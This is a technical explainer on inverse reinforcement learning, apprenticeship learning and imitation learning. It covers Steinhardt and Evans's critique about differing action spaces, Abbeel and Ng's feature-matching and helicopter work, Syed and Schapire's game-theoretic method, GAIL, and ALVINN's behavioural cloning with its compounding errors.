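# Learning from human behaviour without inferring a reward: apprenticeship learning, imitation learning and the problem of different action spaces

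## Three ways to learn from human behaviour, and the argument about their limits

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), apprenticeship learning and imitation learning, a machine (the learner) learns what to do by observing a person (the demonstrator). The demonstrator shows how to do the task, so an engineer does not have to write rules for every situation. IRL infers the demonstrator's goal from their behaviour, expresses it as a numerical score called a reward function, and then looks for behaviour that scores well. Apprenticeship learning looks for behaviour that does about as well as the demonstrator's, by a standard that stays unknown. Imitation learning looks for behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) lists manufacturing, health care, self-driving vehicles and games among the fields that could benefit.

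In AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans thought the proposal promising, and in February 2017 they published a blog post on the ways it could go wrong, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rohin Shah reposted it in 2018 in a sequence on value learning at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The post briefly discusses apprenticeship and imitation learning. Steinhardt and Evans thought that learning without inferring a reward would still leave the problem of interpreting human data. They also thought that human policies would be hard to transfer to software agents, which have different tasks and can take different actions.

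### A decision process with the reward missing

A computer records a driver parking at a supermarket. The car's position and direction at each moment make up its *state*, and the set of all possible states is S. Turning the wheel, braking and accelerating are *actions*, and the set of actions an agent can take is its *action space*, A. A *transition function*, T(s′|s,a), gives the probability that the car ends up in state s′ if the driver takes action a in state s. On dry tarmac a given turn of the wheel nearly always leads to the same place, while on ice it may lead to any of several. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

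A *reward function*, R, scores states, or states and actions. One for parking might give 10 points for stopping between the lines and subtract 100 for touching another car and 1 for every second that passes. The return is the sum of these rewards over the whole manoeuvre. A driver who parks cleanly in 20 seconds gets a return of −10, while one who parks in 12 seconds but hits another car gets −102. Many versions multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

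States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody supplies the rewards, R, and the computer searches for a good policy. Learning from people starts from the same process without R, which Steinhardt and Evans write as MDP∖R, the triple (S, A, T). The computer in the car park has a simulator of the car but no rewards. Instead it has a trajectory, (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), which lists each state and the driver's action in it.

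That triple contains only one action space, A, so the driver who produced the record and the computer that will later park the car must share it. This causes no problem if the computer will work the same wheel and pedals.

### What goes in and what comes out

IRL takes in the MDP∖R and the trajectories and puts out a reward function. The learner then still has to find a policy that does well by it, usually through ordinary reinforcement learning. Getting from behaviour to reward also takes a behavioural model, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe as an account of how the agent's preferences relate to its behaviour. A common choice treats people as noisily optimal: they take better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the reward. Bayes' rule then gives

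P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(R) · ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

where P(R) is the learner's belief in a reward function before it has seen anything, and each factor in the product is the probability that a person with that reward function would do what the driver did.

Suppose the driver passes an empty, sunny bay by the door and parks in a shaded one at the far end. The computer initially assigns equal probability to two reward functions. In one, the shaded bay is worth 2 points and the bay near the door 1; in the other, the values are reversed. A noisily optimal driver who prefers shade takes the shaded bay with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, while a driver who prefers to be near the door takes it with probability of about 0.27. After this choice, the computer assigns a 73% probability to the driver preferring shade. A second choice of the same kind raises that to 88%.

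Apprenticeship learning takes the same inputs and produces a policy. The policy has to get about as much reward as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's reward function, which nobody has written down. The method assumes that the demonstrator acted roughly optimally under that function. If the teacher drives forwards into a parking bay and the apprentice reverses in, the apprentice has succeeded as long as the parking is as good. Imitation learning also produces a policy, but the policy has to resemble the demonstrator's behaviour, so reversing in would count as a fault.

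The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised prediction. A model learns to predict the driver's action from the state. It needs no transition function or reward, and Zare and colleagues note that it takes little compute. Its well-known weakness is covariate shift, which arises because the learner trains on states the driver reached but has to act in states it reaches itself. A small steering error leaves the car at an angle that never occurs in the record, so the learner has no example of how to recover, and the error grows. One remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), lets the learner drive and then has the expert label each state it reached with the right action. This is a lot of work for the expert, and tired experts give late or wrong labels.

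Authors use the names of these methods differently. Zare and colleagues treat behavioural cloning and IRL as the two broad branches of imitation learning. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats imitation as one of several motives for doing IRL. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng titled their 2004 paper "Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning", but some writers use "apprenticeship learning" for everything that starts from demonstrations. Steinhardt and Evans sort the methods by their goal (a reward, a good policy or a similar policy), which is the division that matters for their argument. Under this division, an algorithm that aims at a good policy may still compute a reward function along the way.

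### Why infer a reward, and why not

The case for IRL begins with the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter as a result. Similarly, if the parking score left out the 100-point penalty, the driver who scrapes the neighbour's door would win. Nobody knows how to list everything that a reward function for human values would need to include. *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the three principles that Russell proposes instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. IRL is a technique for learning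 preferences from that behaviour. It also promised plenty of data, since in principle any record of human behaviour could be used.

The learner can also use a reward function to plan. If the function captures what the driver wanted from a parking space, a computer can search for a better manoeuvre than the driver's, or work out what to do in a car park the driver never visited.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour easily goes wrong. Zare and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Doubling every score changes nothing in the driver's behaviour, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The inference also relies on a model of how people choose, which may be false. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. They ran IRL on her choices with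 a model of a person who is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very high probability that the paper mattered less to Alice than the tedium of writing it. When she finally did the work, the estimate went back to about where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give the present too much weight, never gave a high probability that she did not care.

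A mistake about what the person was able to do has similar effects. Suppose that, in the parking example, a delivery van was blocking the bay by the door and the computer's camera missed it. The driver would have taken the only free bay under either reward function, so the computer should have stayed at 50%, but it is at 73%. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors in small simulated grid worlds, where a simulated human demonstrates a route past lava and a robot infers the human's preferences with a wrong idea of which routes the human could have shown. The median loss was zero, since the robot usually arrived at an equally good plan. In the worst class of error, the mean loss was 2.06 points, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2. In that class, the robot considered better routes that were not open to the human,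 and could be unaware of worse routes that the human had turned down. In the extreme case it concluded that the human was seeking out long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the sets of routes at random, which they say is unrealistic, so the experiment shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they would happen with people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reports, from theoretical analysis, that very mild errors in the behavioural model, even just a wrong discount rate, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

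Someone who only wants a car parked doesn't need to know which of two reward functions was the driver's if both lead to the same parking. The same 2024 paper acknowledges that the inferred preferences need not be the true ones when the aim is to replicate an expert. Behavioural cloning doesn't infer preferences at all. Alice's clone would correctly predict "wait" for eight days and "work" on the ninth.

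A learner that copies people also copies what they do against their own interests, such as procrastinating. Some of the examples Steinhardt and Evans use to criticise careless IRL therefore apply equally to imitation. In one, a smoker named Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, but this does not show that he values smoking. A learner that copies Bob would buy cigarettes. In another, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, but it still predicts boring tasks when a short cut to the goal opens up. The same record gives a clone no better basis for taking the short cut. Learning without inferring a reward therefore makes sense when the demonstrator's behaviour is good and the new situations resemble the old ones.

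### The argument in three steps

Steinhardt and Evans begin by conceding that the reward function is a means to building an artificial agent that behaves well. One can define that goal directly, without inferring a reward, as a good policy for the MDP∖R or as a policy similar to the human's. There is little to dispute in this step. Apprenticeship learning still assumes that a reward function exists, but it doesn't require anyone to know what it is.

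Both definitions, however, start from samples of the human's policy, which are pairs of states and actions. In the car park, sensors on the wheel and the pedals can record these pairs. A security camera on a lamp post records only pictures, which don't separate the state from the action, leave much of the scene out of view, and show the driver's foot on the brake at most as a red light. Steinhardt and Evans were thinking of far larger stores of data, such as online videos and history books, and of scenes like two pilots at work in a cockpit. Inferring what people did from such material is a hard problem for IRL, and leaving out the reward doesn't make it easier, because a method that learns only the policy has to solve the same problem.

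That step holds for methods that need to know the actions. Zare and colleagues describe a newer family, imitation from observation, that learns from demonstrations that contain only states. Such a learner could try to reproduce the driver's sequence of car positions without knowing how the driver moved their feet. The post does not discuss this possibility, which considerably weakens the second step where it works.

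IRL infers what the human wanted, so the learner can look for its own way of getting it, whereas a policy only describes what the human did. Steinhardt and Evans object that "Humans and AI systems face vastly different tasks and have different action spaces." They write that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in videos and books, and that transfer is difficult even between tasks as similar as a person's driving in the 1930s and a self-driving car's in 2016. In the car park example, suppose the driver's car has a clutch and the computer's car is electric and has none. A cloned policy would then specify no action the computer could take wherever the driver pressed the clutch to change gear. A reward for resting between the lines without touching anything would apply to both cars unchanged.

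The example overstates the contrast. A reward function may score actions as well as states, and one that rewards smooth clutch work is as useless in the electric car as the policy is. IRL also depends on the human's action space, because it has to judge what the human could have done but did not. Freedman and colleagues distinguish this set of options from the robot's own actions. A difference between the two action spaces can therefore cause problems for IRL when it interprets the human's behaviour, and for imitation when it chooses an action. Steinhardt and Evans also made their claim in a few sentences, without an experiment or an estimate of how much a policy loses when it is transferred from one agent to another. The loss can be small, as with the clutch, or almost total, as when a program that can only send text is given a human policy for making coffee.

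### Four questions to ask of any case

The strength of the argument depends on the answers to four questions, and those answers can differ from one another for the same demonstrator and learner.

Sensors in a car record the driver's actions, and logs of computer use can store each click together with what was on the screen. Video and text mostly do not record actions, so a learner that uses them needs action recognition or a method that works from states alone.

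The learner cannot always perform the demonstrator's actions. The two may have identical controls, or the learner may lack a few of the demonstrator's actions, as the electric car does. If they have no actions in common, learning depends on a correspondence, which is a mapping between the demonstrator's states and actions and the learner's. A reward function does not provide this mapping, so someone has to supply it or the learner has to learn it.

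*Are the task and the environment the same?* Steinhardt and Evans mention different tasks and different action spaces together, but either can occur without the other. A computer using the driver's wheel and pedals can fail on ice, where the same actions move the car differently, while a computer with different controls may have no trouble parking in the same bay on the same dry day if it aims to match the car's positions. Covariate shift is a mild form of changed environment that arises even when nothing outside the learner has changed.

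The learner and the demonstrator can have different information. Steinhardt and Evans raise this problem for inverse reinforcement learning with the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that the person likes walking. A learner that imitates the person avoids this false inference but makes the same pointless trip. The learner can also lack information that the demonstrator had. For example, if a driver brakes because a passenger shouts, and the recording has no sound, the learner can be left with two identical sequences of images where the driver brakes in only one.

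## Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning: matching an expert without knowing the reward

A good motorway driver keeps a safe distance, stays well away from the kerb, holds a reasonable speed and doesn't change lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but can't confidently say how much each of these should count. Engineers usually deal with this by adjusting the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Following a recorded route doesn't work on a motorway, because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng instead list the things that might matter, measure how much of each the expert's driving contains, and search for a policy with the same totals.

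### Feature expectations

The things that might matter are *features*. In each state s, a vector φ(s) holds k numbers between 0 and 1. One of them might be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward function is a weighted sum of the features,

R*(s) = w* · φ(s)

where nobody knows the weights w*, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

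μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return of a policy is w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the true weights are.

Suppose a road has two lanes and a barrier on either side. The first feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane, and the second is 1 when it is in the left. With a discount factor of 0.875, a feature that is always 1 adds up to 1 + 0.875 + 0.875² + … = 8, so a car that never leaves the right lane has feature expectations of (8, 0). The expert moves left to pass lorries and spends a quarter of the time in the left lane, which gives (6, 2). The left lane is so busy that no car can spend more than half its time there, so the policy that uses it most has feature expectations of (4, 4).

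Abbeel and Ng let the learner mix policies by picking one at random at the start of each journey and following it to the end. An equal mixture of the policies with feature expectations (8, 0) and (4, 4) has feature expectations of (6, 2), the same as the expert's. But on any one journey the learner either never overtakes or spends half its time in the left lane, and the expert does neither. If the true weights are 0.6 for the right lane and 0.4 for the left, the two policies have returns of 4.8 and 4.0, which average to the expert's return of 4.4. Many other policies would also match the expert. In the course slides *Robot Learning*, Songhwai Oh lists this as a weakness of feature matching ("too many solutions") and then presents a method that uses maximum entropy to choose among them.

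A learner that only comes close to the expert's totals loses little. If the distance between μ(π) and the expert's feature expectations μ_E is at most ε, then

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w* is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. In the example, a learner at (6.3, 1.7) is 0.42 away from the expert, so its return is at most 0.42 below the expert's, whatever the expert cares about.

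This is true whatever the expert cares about, provided the features record it. If the expert hates being stuck behind lorries, the mixture does worse than the expert in a way that neither feature captures. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the features leave out. A separate feature for every combination of state and action would avoid the problem, because such features can express any reward function. But the learner would then have far more totals to match, and it would have to behave much more like the expert to match them. The choice of features therefore decides how close apprenticeship learning comes to imitation.

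### The max-margin algorithm

The learner starts with the MDP∖R, the list of features and some recordings of the expert. It averages the feature totals over the recordings to estimate μ_E. (If the features describe only states, it needs no record of the expert's actions.) The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
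3. If t is no greater than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat w · φ as the reward function and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng describe step 2 as an inverse reinforcement learning step because it produces a guess at the reward function the expert is optimising. Mathematically, it is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert, and the other contains the learner's policies.

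On the two-lane road, suppose the first policy stays in the right lane, at (8, 0). The expert differs from it by (−2, 2). The weights that maximize this difference are (−0.71, 0.71), which give a margin of 2.83. These weights penalize the right lane and reward the left, so the computer next finds the policy at (4, 4). No weights now put the expert ahead of both policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. A final calculation finds the mixture of the two policies closest to the expert, which is half of each.

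A designer who dislikes the coin toss can instead pick one policy from the collection. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in it does as well as the expert to within ε, and a small extension of the method leaves at most k + 1 policies to inspect. On the two-lane road with the weights above, the one to pick would be the policy that never leaves the right lane, but the designer has to recognise that it is better without help from the algorithm.

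Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop ends. The number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)). For the result to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

recordings of the expert. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge road network is no harder than a small one if the features are the same. The numbers can still be large. For the two-lane road, with ε at 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, the second formula gives about 4,500 journeys. This is a worst-case figure, and the algorithm needed far fewer recordings in the experiments.

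### Grid worlds and driving styles

The first experiments used grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, with one feature for each region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler ones that copied actions. One repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned which actions the expert tended to take in each region. The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The cell-by-cell copying algorithm needed far more demonstrations, and the two region-based ones never reached that level, because a rule that treats all 256 cells of a region alike cannot represent the expert's policy.

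These grids suited the algorithm very well because the expert was optimal, the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features, and the algorithm was given the exact transition function. The pure copier could not generalise from one cell to another, and any modern form of behavioural cloning would do better. Still, the experiment shows why a short list of features reduces the number of demonstrations needed, since 64 totals are much easier to estimate than the right action in each of 16,384 cells.

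The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions were to steer into one of three lanes or to drive off the road on the left or the right. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by looking at the results.

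All five policies looked like the driving styles they had learned from. The nice driver had no collisions and spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, while the learned policy had a collision figure of 0.0001 and spent 60.4% of the time there. For the nasty driver, the collision figures were 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learner, but their lane use matched less closely, with the human in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learner 32%. The experiment had no true reward function, so Abbeel and Ng could not say how well the policies did by the driver's own standard.

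The weights mostly made sense too. In one style the driver left the road on the right and came back only to ram cars, and in another the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. Both styles had a collision figure of 0.06, but the algorithm gave collisions the largest of the published weights in the first and the smallest in the second. It apparently distinguished a driver who meant to hit cars from one who didn't care. However, Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

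### Flying a helicopter with the pilot's own controls

The weights turned out to matter when Abbeel and Ng worked with a real helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) taught a radio-controlled helicopter to do flips, rolls and funnels (fast circles with the nose or tail pointing to the centre). Their reward function had 24 features, and they tried to find the weights by running the 2004 algorithm on a human pilot's flight. Many of the intermediate weights produced policies that were unsafe to fly, which would have been harmless in a simulator but could destroy a real helicopter. They therefore chose the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. They say this followed the idea of the algorithm, though it did not follow its exact procedure.

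In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) had the computer learn the flight path a pilot was trying to fly. They used about 20 minutes of flight data to build a rough model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The pilot then flew a manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept the best five or so attempts. Each attempt went wrong in a different way, so they treated them all as noisy versions of one intended path. Their algorithm lined up the recordings in time and looked for a path that agreed with them and obeyed the helicopter's dynamics. Simple averaging would not have recovered the intended path, because the pilot flew at a different pace each time and the average of several possible paths can be one that no helicopter could follow. The engineers could also give the algorithm advice, such as that a good flip stays in one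 place.

The engineers chose a reward function only after the path had been inferred. It penalised any departure from that path, and they found that a fairly wide range of such functions worked. The computer therefore learned where the pilot had meant to go, not why he flew as he did, and the reward function kept it on course.

The pilot and the program had the same action space in an unusually literal sense. Both controlled the helicopter through four inputs: two for tilting it, one for turning it and one for thrust. The program's commands went into a port on the back of the pilot's own transmitter, which sent them instead of the pilot's while he held down a switch. The signals were essentially the same as if the computer had moved the sticks. The program got its information from cameras on the ground and sensors on board, but no translation was needed between its actions and the pilot's.

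The method worked well under these conditions. On the first autonomous run of an airshow of more than ten manoeuvres, the helicopter's typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after the program refined its model with data from its own flights. The pilot agreed that the program flew better than he had in his demonstrations. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The engineers had repeatedly failed to write down a path for this manoeuvre by hand, but the program flew the learned path at the first attempt. It also landed the helicopter with the engine off in all 25 attempts.

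The helicopter shows how a learner can surpass its demonstrator without knowing his reward function. If the demonstrator's errors vary from one attempt to the next, the learner can remove them. A fault that the pilot repeated every time would have become part of the inferred path, unless the engineers' advice ruled it out. The helicopter does not test Steinhardt and Evans's doubts about transfer, because its designers had removed the difference in actions between pilot and learner.

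### A reward that only has to tell the learner from the expert

The 2004 algorithm computes a reward function in each round only to bring the learner's feature expectations closer to the expert's. On the two-lane road, it used weights of (−0.71, 0.71), which penalise driving in the right lane, although the expert spends three quarters of the time there and may well prefer it. These weights worked because they moved the learner away from a policy that used the right lane too much. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward function.

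The method therefore needs no model of how people choose, such as the one that failed for Alice. Estimating feature expectations requires only counting. Abbeel and Ng do not require the expert to be optimal, and they guarantee the learner's performance only relative to the expert's. A learner that matches a poor expert will also perform poorly, but the algorithm works without an explanation of the expert's mistakes.

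The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, suggests calling the computed reward a classifier. He describes "Eva", who learns to tell "Hugh", the human expert, from every strategy that "Arthur", the learner, has tried so far. Arthur then looks for a strategy that Eva will mistake for Hugh's. In the two-lane road example, the weights after the first round show only that a car that uses the left lane more is more likely to be the expert. Christiano thinks "reward function" is also a fair name, since the classifier should end up rewarding successful human-like performance. He concludes that the method directly imitates the expert, will never do better and will copy every quirk that a weighted sum of features can measure. This is true of the final mixture, but a designer who picks a single policy from the collection may get one that does better than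 the expert.

The classifier causes trouble when the learner cannot do what the expert does. In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. Eva may learn to judge that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars he can't get and scores few points, even if he could have matched the human's score in some other way.

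The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose the learner's car cannot enter the left lane but can pull on to a hard shoulder, where neither feature counts. It starts in the right lane, at (8, 0). The weights (−0.71, 0.71) penalise driving in the right lane, so the best it can do is sit on the shoulder, at (0, 0). The mixture closest to the expert's (6, 2) is then (6, 0), which means driving in the right lane on three journeys out of four and sitting on the hard shoulder on the fourth. With the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this earns 3.6. The expert earns 4.4, and the learner would have earned 4.8 by just staying in its lane. The guarantee assumes that some mixture of the learner's policies can reach the expert's totals, so this result does not contradict it. When the action spaces differ, that assumption may be false, and the closest match can then be worse than a policy that makes no attempt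 to match. Christiano also worries that imitating a person can be harder than doing the task.

### How an apprentice can beat the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007) observe in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that an apprentice that only matches the expert will do badly if the expert does. Their method allows the apprentice to do better than the expert, but the designer must specify whether each feature is good or bad (speed might be good and collisions bad, for instance). The designer then defines every feature so that more of it is better, which means the unknown weights are never negative and add up to 1.

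Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between the apprentice, who picks a (mixed) policy ψ, and an opponent, who picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

The apprentice can always get at least zero. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent chooses first. The apprentice can then play the best policy for the chosen weights, and the expert cannot do better than that. If v* is greater than zero, the apprentice does better than the expert under every set of weights the designer allows.

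Suppose both lanes of the example road are good, but the expert wastes a quarter of the time on a grass verge, which gives feature expectations of (5, 1). Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would match those expectations and waste the same amount of time. An apprentice at (6, 2) has one more of each feature, so its value is exactly 1 higher than the expert's, whatever the weights.

To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire begin with equal weights on all features. In each round, the computer finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy's totals were worst relative to the expert's. To use the final policy, the computer picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of k, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows with k times the logarithm of k.

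They tested this method in a small driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a simpler version of their max-margin method.

| Demonstrator | Learner | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | (the expert itself) | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
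| Fast expert | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Syed and Schapire | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | (the expert itself) | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Syed and Schapire | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced the bad expert's driving, including the crashes, while the new algorithm drove faster and hit nothing. But the new algorithm drove the same way with no expert at all. Its improvement on the bad expert came from the designer's knowledge that crashes are bad, and the demonstration seems to have added nothing. The fast expert did change how the apprentice drove, partly for the worse. The apprentice has to do at least as well as the expert even if only speed matters, so it had to drive fast, and at that speed it still had a collision every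 two seconds.

The designer also has to get the sign of each feature right. If a feature marked as good is actually bad, the true weights lie outside the set the opponent can choose from, and the guarantee no longer applies. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is uncertain. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is zero and the apprentice is back to copying the expert.

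### Removing the separate reward step

Both algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, which is slow in a large environment. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a reward function at such expense if the aim is only to act like the expert. (They write of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

Their answer uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which gives the discounted frequency of every pair of state and action:

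ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

An occupancy measure is a set of feature expectations with a separate feature for every state-action pair. No two policies that choose actions from the current state alone have the same occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches the expert's behaviour. If the state included the lorry ahead, the coin-tossing driver on the two-lane road would not match the expert.

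Ho and Ermon consider a common form of IRL, allow it any cost function, and follow it with reinforcement learning. They prove that the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, meaning that it visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. In this calculation, the cost of each pair rises or falls until the learner's visits match the expert's. The costs are no longer needed once the policy is found. Restricting them to weighted sums of features gives the earlier apprenticeship algorithms, which can handle large environments but may fail to imitate the expert if the features are badly chosen.

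Exact matching is useless in practice, since a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most pairs of states and actions, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore train two neural networks against each other, as in the generative adversarial networks already used to produce images. One network, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner and not the expert. The other network is the learner's policy. In each round, the discriminator gets slightly better at telling the two apart, and the policy then changes slightly to make its behaviour more like the expert's. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures are the same.

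This arrangement resembles the one between Christiano's Eva and Arthur. Ho and Ermon say that one can interpret the discriminator as a local cost function that guides the policy, so a kind of reward remains. But the algorithm no longer works out a reward function and then solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for it, and the designer no longer has to supply a list of features.

They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. It nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. The older feature-based methods did well on the simple tasks but did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Behavioural cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target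 with a simulated arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

The method needs few demonstrations, but the learner needed about as many trials in the environment as the expert had needed to learn from the true cost function. That many trials are far easier to run in a simulator than on a road. The method also needs a record of the expert's actions, because the discriminator takes both states and actions as input, and the learner must be able to take those same actions. Ho and Ermon's experiments met both conditions because the experts in all nine tasks were programs that had learned in the same simulated bodies.

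## Learning to drive from human drivers

Driving is well suited to copying a human policy. Sensors can record how the driver steers, brakes and accelerates, and the computer uses the same controls, so the learner doesn't have to recognise the driver's actions or map them onto its own. Abbeel and Ng's simulated cars matched a driver's feature totals, but most other systems that learn to drive from people use behavioural cloning, predicting the driver's action directly from the view of the road.

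### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* describes the first version, which trained on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a person's driving. Each image was paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After training, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human's driving, but he foresaw that a record of good driving would contain no examples of how to get back to the middle of the road, because a good driver stays there.

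*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the solution Pomerleau had by 1991. His network takes a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels and passes it through five hidden units to 30 output units, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drives at about 4 miles per hour while the network learns to predict the steering. From each camera image, the software makes 14 more, which show the road as it would look if the van were between 0.25 and 1.75 metres too far to the left or right, and it adjusts the steering direction to match. If the driver is going straight ahead, for example, the image from a metre too far left is paired with an instruction to steer right. The driver never made these corrections, so the network learned them from the engineer's geometric calculations.

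On a long straight stretch, the network would also lose its ability to take bends, so Pomerleau kept a store of 200 scenes. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten scenes that the network predicted best and five others chosen at random. The random replacements removed the driver's occasional mistakes, which would otherwise have stayed in the store because the network could not learn to predict them.

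After five minutes of training, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove the van for up to half a mile, until the van reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection. The networks had outputs for steering but not for the brake or the throttle.

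### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone takes the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the driver reaches, and a bad step loses at most 1 point. If errors didn't affect later steps, the clone would lose about Tε more points than the driver over a journey of T steps. But because of covariate shift, one error makes others more likely, and in the worst case every later step is bad too.

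Until its first error, the clone passes through exactly the states the driver would have passed through. The probability that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate at that step on the driver's own states. After that, the clone can lose at most one point on each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Adding up over all the steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

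where ε is the average of the εₜ. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T.

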